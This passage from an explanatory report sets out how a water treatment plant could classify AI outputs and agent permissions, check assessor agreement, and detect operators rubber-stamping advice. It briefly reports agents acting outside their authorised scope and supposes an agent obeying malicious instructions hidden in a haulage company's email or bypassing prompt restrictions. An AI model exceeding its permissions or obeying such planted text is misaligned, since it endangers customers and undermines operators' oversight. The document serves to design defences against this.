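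Omissions need particular care because doing nothing doesn't trigger a barrier. If a planner has to book each calibration and an AI's advice persuades them not to, the omission leaves no trace. If the software books each calibration automatically and only an authorised person can move it, the planner has to do something visible to follow the bad advice.

Some harmful actions have no good control point. A contractor might ask the assistant which two cleaning products they can mix, and no controller can block the mixing if the answer is wrong. In such cases, the plant still has to depend on filtering, training and keeping dangerous products apart. It can also restrict the chat function to quoting passages from approved manuals, which makes it less useful but makes its answers easier to check.

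With these controls in place, the plant could register "answers that quote the approved manuals" as a separate output type with its own class. Other free text would keep its default of no permission. Staff could still read it, but they could not act on a suggestion about the pump until somebody justified it with other evidence.

### Permissions for agents

An AI agent's mistakes can take effect without a person acting on its advice. In 2026, leading AI developers reported that some of their own agents had acted outside their authorised scope. A class based only on the intended task can't cover such actions.

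At the plant, an agent books the lorry for dried sludge, which is a class 1 task. Suppose it uses the maintenance planner's account, which can also move the analyser's calibration date. The agent might move that date if it misreads an instruction or follows malicious text hidden in an email from the haulage company. This is the worst action its account allows, and it is in class 4, so the agent belongs in class 4 until its account can only book lorries.

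The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), distinguishes an agent's action-space, the range of actions its tools and permissions allow, from its autonomy, how far it can decide for itself how to reach a goal. It lists the scope and reversibility of an agent's actions among the factors that affect a failure's severity, and autonomy among those that affect its likelihood. This supports grading consequences by an agent's reach. Detailed instructions may make the lorry agent less likely to alter the calibration date, but they don't change the consequences if it does.

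An agent may be able to do more than its list of tools suggests. Some agents operate a computer by clicking and typing, and IMDA notes that they can take any action a person can take with a computer and browser. On a control room workstation, this could include opening the setpoint screen. An agent that can instruct a second agent also has indirect access to whatever the second one can do.

The plant has reason to treat the agent as a class 4 hazard even though it doesn't treat the planner, who has the same account, as one. The planner knows why the calibration matters and moves one job at a time, whereas an agent could move fifty in a minute. Narrowing an agent's account is also usually easy. If the maintenance software is too old to offer limited accounts, the plant can put a small conventional program between the agent and the software. That program would hold the password, accept a collection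 date from the agent and do nothing else.

Telling the agent "never change a calibration date" is not enough. In a case study of OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform, IMDA recommends enforcing human approval through system-level controls where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" a restriction in its prompt. IMDA also recommends attempting forbidden actions before deployment. The plant's tester should therefore instruct the agent to move the calibration and confirm that the maintenance software blocks the change when the agent attempts it. The agent also needs its own identity in the logs, as both IMDA and the cybersecurity agencies advise, so that its changes are not attributed to the planner.

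IMDA's framework includes an example of permissions by tier. Dayos, an enterprise automation company, built an agent for its own IT support and scored each type of request by the severity of a mistake, its reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step:

| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Resolve the request with the user; no engineer takes part, but a reviewer audits a sample later |
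| 30% | Corrections to links between systems, failed connections | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Security changes, changes to live software | Nothing |

The structure is similar to the plant's, and the top tier shows that a company selling automation can still choose to leave some tasks to people. But the case study gives no error rates, and the reversibility scores depend on the setting. Dayos treats every action in the lowest tier as reversible. At a waterworks, an administrator can withdraw wrongly granted access in seconds, but someone may already have used it to change the dose. An access request there should have a higher class if it could open a route to the control network.

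### Delay, fatigue and workarounds

Approval takes time. The Government of Canada, for example, suggests allowing one to three months for a peer review. If the plant had 20 output types and reviewed them one after another for two months each, the reviews would take 40 months. Reviewing only the three class 4 outputs would take six months. Delay can also reduce safety, because a good assistant might prevent some of the dosing errors that operators make without it. This is a reason to approve outputs in the low classes within days and spend the reviewers' time on the top class.

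The second drawback is approval fatigue. IMDA warns that continuous human oversight of agents can lead to automation bias and alert fatigue, and considers it impractical at scale. It gives no figures for how quickly people's attention declines. At the plant, the free-text filter would add about eight blocked answers a day to the 32 recommended doses per shift.

The plant can reduce the number of approvals by reserving them for decisions that need judgement. It might, for instance, require a second person's approval only for dose changes that exceed the limit per shift. IMDA also recommends monitoring how often people override an agent and how long they take to respond. An operator who approves each dose within two seconds can't be comparing it with the flow and the analyser. A slow approval is weaker evidence that the operator did check carefully, because they may have been answering the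 phone.

Strict permissions also encourage workarounds. An operator who can't see output C may photograph the trend screen and ask a chatbot on their own phone for a dose. That chatbot isn't in the register, hasn't been tested with planted errors and has no log that the plant can read. The ban would have replaced an assistant that engineers could examine with one they don't know about. The controller would still reject a dose of 0.2, which is another advantage of enforcing limits at the equipment. But managers should ask operators which AI tools they use, without punishing honest answers, and offer an approved tool for the harmless questions.

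A limit that blocks a correct action can lead staff to use a more dangerous workaround. During an exceptional flood, the water might need a dose of 3.4 milligrams per litre, but the controller would block anything above 3.0. Without an official override, someone may find the engineering password, raise the limit to 10 and leave it there. The plant should provide an emergency override that requires two people, allows a dose only up to a second fixed ceiling below the trip limit, and expires at the end of the shift.

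## Keeping the classification correct

If a class is wrong, the permission based on it is unsound. At the plant, the class may rest on one assessor's judgement, and another assessor might have chosen differently. Even a correct class can become wrong when the assistant or the plant changes.

### Whether assessors agree

Experts can differ widely when they grade the same thing. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026), 50 IT and security professionals read a fictitious company's answers to 18 questions about its cybersecurity and rated the risk of each from 0 to 10. The average rating was 3.6, with a standard deviation of 2.44. If the ratings followed a bell curve, two people picked at random would differ by almost three points on average when rating the same answer. Senior staff and specialists agreed only slightly more, with a standard deviation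 of 2.41. The instructions explained only the two ends of the scale, so people may have disagreed partly about what a 4 means.

Assessors seem to agree more often when they share definitions and train with them. In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 hazard assessments from car industry projects, all about vehicles that accelerate when they shouldn't. After training on the definitions, two engineers agreed on about 90% of the entries. However, they were reviewing grades that earlier workshops had assigned, and accepting a colleague's grade is easier than arriving at the same one alone.

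In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), four raters independently sorted 87 requirements of the EU's AI Act into three categories. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.69, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed least on the category that needed the most knowledge of AI risks. Specialist judgement also leads to disagreement in medicine. In *K-Bench* (2026), pairs of clinicians chose the same severity of suicide risk 65.7% of the time.

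None of these people graded the consequences of AI advice, so the plant should measure its own assessors' agreement. A simple percentage can mislead when most outputs are in one class. Suppose two assessors classify 20 outputs, each puts 16 in class 4 and four in class 3, and they agree on 16 of the 20. That is 80% agreement, but they would agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% by chance. The corresponding kappa for two raters is:

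(0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.38

This is much less reassuring than 80%. The assessors should also compare their grades, because they can choose the same class for different reasons. For example, both might put the advice to postpone calibration (output B) in class 4, one only because its influence is strong and the other because the outcome is unrecoverable. If the planner later passes the tests with planted errors, only the first assessor would lower the class to 3.

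### Real systems under the AI Act

Studies of the AI Act show that people often can't decide which class a system belongs to. In March 2023, while legislators were still negotiating the law, appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023) reported that 18% of the AI systems in its sample were high-risk, 42% were low-risk, and 40% were unclear.

A newer study, appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, covers 628 German startups. Its researchers collected 2,451 uses of AI from public descriptions and gave each company the class of its riskiest use. They couldn't classify 69 companies (11%), and 25.4% of the other 559 were high-risk. The unclear share is much smaller than in 2023, but the samples and the legal texts differ, so the law hasn't necessarily become easier to apply. One case was unclear because the public description didn't explain how customers would use the product, battery-analysis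 software that could be high-risk if it performs a safety function in critical infrastructure.

The institute concludes that the high-risk share is well above the 5% to 15% that the European Commission expected in 2021. This comparison is weak because the Commission estimated a share of applications, while the institute classified each company by its riskiest application. With about four applications per company, if 7% of applications were high-risk and their risk levels were independent, a quarter of companies would have at least one high-risk application. The institute also left out the exemptions in Article 6(3), which could lower the share.

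People who know their own system well can still struggle to classify it. In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) gave 78 employees of a large industrial company an online questionnaire for classifying AI systems. Eleven used it while researchers watched, and "safety component" was among the terms that confused them, partly because EU machinery law defines it differently. Some participants considered possible misuse when the question was about intended use. Of the 67 who worked alone, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions. The researchers didn't check whether the classifications were right, so employees who reported no difficulty may still have chosen the wrong class.

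### Language models as assessors

Wu and colleagues' results are discouraging for an organisation that wants a language model to classify hundreds of output types. They gave nine models the driving situation and asked for the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL). On a 0-to-1 score that weights rare and common levels equally, the best result was 0.261. A different model had the highest share of correct answers, 53%. A few fixed rules about speed, distance and weather did better on the 0-to-1 score than five of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

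Requiring the models to write out their reasoning first made the most dangerous error more common. Given three solved examples, the models wrongly classified 14.9% of the events that needed an ASIL as not needing one. When they also had to write out their reasoning, this rose to 41.0%. A reviewer could easily trust the answers with reasoning more. The models were good at naming the people at risk but often left out details that affect the grade, such as a downhill road or the distance to the car ahead. Stronger models have appeared since, but a buyer would need similar evidence for them.

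In the cybersecurity study, five models gave an average rating of 1.94, compared with the professionals' 3.6. The models rated the answers lower but put them in a similar order (correlation 0.81). The professionals' average may not be correct, but if an organisation set its class limits using people's ratings and then applied them to the models' ratings, many items would be placed in too low a class.

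Language models may also miss hazards that arise from several mild signs together. Iqbal (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment*, tested five older or smaller models on 60 scenarios. They almost always recognised a single reading above its limit but scored near zero on precautionary warnings when several readings were high but all below their limits. At the plant, muddy water, a low dose and a half-full tank could be dangerous together even if each is acceptable alone.

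Two studies of legal classification report better results, but both tests were easier than grading a new system unaided. The appliedAI Institute for Europe had five models vote on each use. Their vote matched the reviewers' final class for 89.6% of companies, and in 57 of the 58 mismatches the models had chosen a higher class. The reviewers saw the models' answer before deciding, which probably increased agreement. *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues, 2026) reports F1 scores of 0.87 for prohibited uses and 0.85 for high-risk ones, where F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. A language model had written the test scenarios to fit each class, so they were probably clearer than real products.

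Models therefore err in both directions, depending on the task and the prompt. The plant could recheck a class because of a model's answer, but it shouldn't let the answer lower the class.

### Why classes come out too low

Honest assessors can set a class too high or too low, but the people who assign it usually benefit from a lower one. A 2021 study for the European Commission, cited by the appliedAI Institute for Europe, estimated that complying with the AI Act would cost a 50-person company €216,000 to €319,000 for one product in the first year. The estimate predates the final law, but avoiding even part of that cost would matter to a small company. At the plant, a low class benefits the project team but leaves customers with most of the risk. A class 1 output can take effect on the first day, while a class 4 output may have no effect until someone has paid for tests and perhaps a second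 analyser.

The team with this incentive often does the grading. According to *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026), the Act leaves part of the assessment of concrete risk to the provider or deployer, because its criteria are often abstract. This is hard to avoid because the developers know the system best, although they also know which grade would delay their project.

A narrow description of the intended use can lower the class even if everything in it is true. If the vendor describes output C as "information to support operator awareness", an assessor may rate its influence as weak, even though the operator enters the recommended dose a minute later. Schnitzer and colleagues found that people classified systems more confidently when the purpose was clearly defined. A clear description that omits the main use could make assessors just as confident in the wrong class.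 The assessor should therefore watch someone use the output, or at least ask what the operator will do differently after reading it.

None of this shows how often teams deliberately choose a class that is too low. An organisation can take precautions without suspecting its staff, because a tired engineer who wants to finish the form can also choose too low a class.

### Review, publication and audit

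The simplest precaution is to have a second assessor from outside the project grade the output before seeing the first assessor's grades. If they disagree, the higher class applies until they have worked out why.

Audits should concentrate on low classes, because people waiting for permission will complain about a class that is too high, but nobody will complain about one that is too low until something goes wrong. Suppose the plant has 60 outputs in classes 1 and 2, and six of them belong higher. An auditor who regrades 15 at random has about an 84% chance of finding at least one of the six, which would justify checking the rest.

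Publication lets outsiders look for mistakes. Canada has the longest record of the schemes considered so far, because its federal departments have had to assess automated decision systems and publish the results since April 2019. Kaye reports in *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* that they had published 22 assessments by August 2024, nearly half of them from the immigration department. The officials in charge told her that quality had improved but remained uneven. IT departments had often led the early assessments without enough knowledge of law or social effects. Quality was better when several professions took part and when departments consulted the central team, which was optional.

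The publications have been useful to people outside government. Kaye describes immigration lawyers who rely on them as their main public source on the systems that sort their clients' applications. A supporting document for one assessment helped the lawyers discover that travel history and country of origin affected how a system categorised applicants. One of them, who had criticised the assessment process, welcomed this disclosure.

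This is evidence that publication makes systems easier to question, but it doesn't show that the impact levels were right. Kaye interviewed officials and a lawyer and didn't regrade the assessments. The total of 22 is also hard to interpret without knowing how many systems should have had an assessment.

One goal of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) was to "increase and verify" departments' compliance. The Secretariat proposed that a senior official approve each assessment and sign a compliance summary before the system goes live. It also proposed to publish an annual overview.

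A waterworks may have security reasons not to publish its trip limits, but it could still share its classifications and the reasons for them with its regulator and with other waterworks that use the same assistant. If nine of them put dosing advice in class 4 and the tenth puts it in class 2, either the tenth plant is much safer or someone has misclassified the advice.

### When to classify again

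A class applies to one output type in one context of use, so a change to either can make it wrong. The plant should reopen the register entry after any of these events:

| Event | Example at the plant | What may change |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | A new version ends shift summaries with suggestions | The summary (A) now proposes actions, so its influence is no longer weak |
| New tool | The assistant gets an account in the maintenance software | It can move a calibration date itself |
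| New data connection | The assistant starts to read the weekly hand samples | The planner loses the independent evidence for checking output B |
| New user group | Trainees start to use the recommended doses | They can't judge a dose without the assistant |
| Changed plant | The town grows and needs more water | Bad water reaches customers sooner |
| Advice has become the decision | Operators enter the recommended dose without checking it | Influence returns to strong |

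A class can change even if nobody changes the AI. In the growing town, if the flow through the storage tank rises by half, water reaches customers in 80 minutes instead of two hours. The operator's 45-minute response then takes more than half the available time, so the shift summary no longer counts as recoverable by people. Under the plant's rule, it moves from class 3 to class 4.

A model update usually doesn't change how severe the consequences could be, because the pump and the tank are the same. But it can change what the outputs contain, and it makes earlier evidence about how well operators check them less reliable. Operators who caught obvious errors from the old version may miss more plausible errors from the new one, so the plant should repeat the tests with planted errors.

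A new data source can change the class under the AI Act too. The appliedAI Institute for Europe gives the example of shift-planning software, which might be low-risk if it uses predicted customer numbers but could easily become high-risk if it uses employees' characteristics. A company that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's role, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026).

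The plant will miss some of these events unless they automatically prompt a check of the classification. It can add a question to its existing engineering change form about which AI outputs depend on the equipment, and its contract with the vendor can require notice before each update. The affected permission should lapse until someone has confirmed the class. Some changes happen too gradually to prompt anyone to fill in a form, so the plant also needs scheduled reviews. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat suggests more frequent reviews for systems that are at the top two impact levels, affect many people, or operate in surroundings that change quickly.

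### When advice has become the decision

The last event in the table produces no change form, because operators may gradually stop checking over several months without anyone deciding that they should. Suppose the plant has met all the conditions for credit, output C is in class 3, and the assistant recommends a dose every two hours. After a year, operators have accepted 99% of the recommendations.

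A short calculation shows how little this rate reveals about whether they still check the advice:

acceptance rate = (1 − e) × (1 − f) + e × (1 − c)

Suppose e is the share of recommendations that are wrong, f is the share of correct ones that operators reject, and c is the share of wrong ones that they catch. If e is 1 in 10,000 and f is 1%, operators accept 98.99% of recommendations when they catch every error (c = 1) and 99.00% when they catch none (c = 0). The acceptance rate barely changes because errors are so rare.

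The plant therefore has to keep planting errors (also called seeding) after the system goes live. The acceptance rate and the rejection rate for seeded errors are much more informative together:

| Acceptance of ordinary advice | Rejection of seeded errors | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The advice is good and people check it |
| High | Low | The advice has become the decision |
| Low | High | People check, but the advice is poor or they distrust it |
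| Low | Low | People reject advice for reasons unrelated to its quality |

One seeded error every two weeks gives 26 a year, among 4,380 recommendations. If operators catch 90% of errors, they would miss six or more of the 26 only about 4% of the time, so six misses in a year are good evidence that the check has weakened. Output C would then return to class 4, and operators would choose doses from the table until the check works again. The 26 errors are enough to judge the arrangement as a whole, but each of six operators would see only about four a year, too few to judge any one of them.

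A separate program has to recognise each seeded dose and stop it before it reaches the controller. The screen should then show the operator the genuine recommendation. Staff should know that the plant seeds errors, and managers shouldn't punish people for missing one. Otherwise operators may reject good advice to be safe, which would raise the rejection rate without improving the check.

Review time gives an earlier warning because every recommendation produces a measurement. If a proper check takes two minutes and the typical review has fallen from 110 seconds to 15, people are probably skipping steps. The plant should also compare review times in easy and difficult conditions. A careful check usually takes longer when the river is in flood, so equally short reviews in both conditions are a sign that operators aren't checking carefully.

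The plant can also ask operators, for a sample of recommendations, to write down the dose they would choose before they see the assistant's. If the two figures differ noticeably on 20 occasions and the operator adopts the assistant's on 19, the plant can no longer count the operator as an independent check, even though the assistant's doses may be better.

Managers can cause this shift. If a supervisor asks for a written reason whenever an operator departs from the recommendation, but never when the operator accepts it, accepting becomes the easier choice on a busy night. The plant could instead ask for a short reason for a random sample of both kinds of decision.
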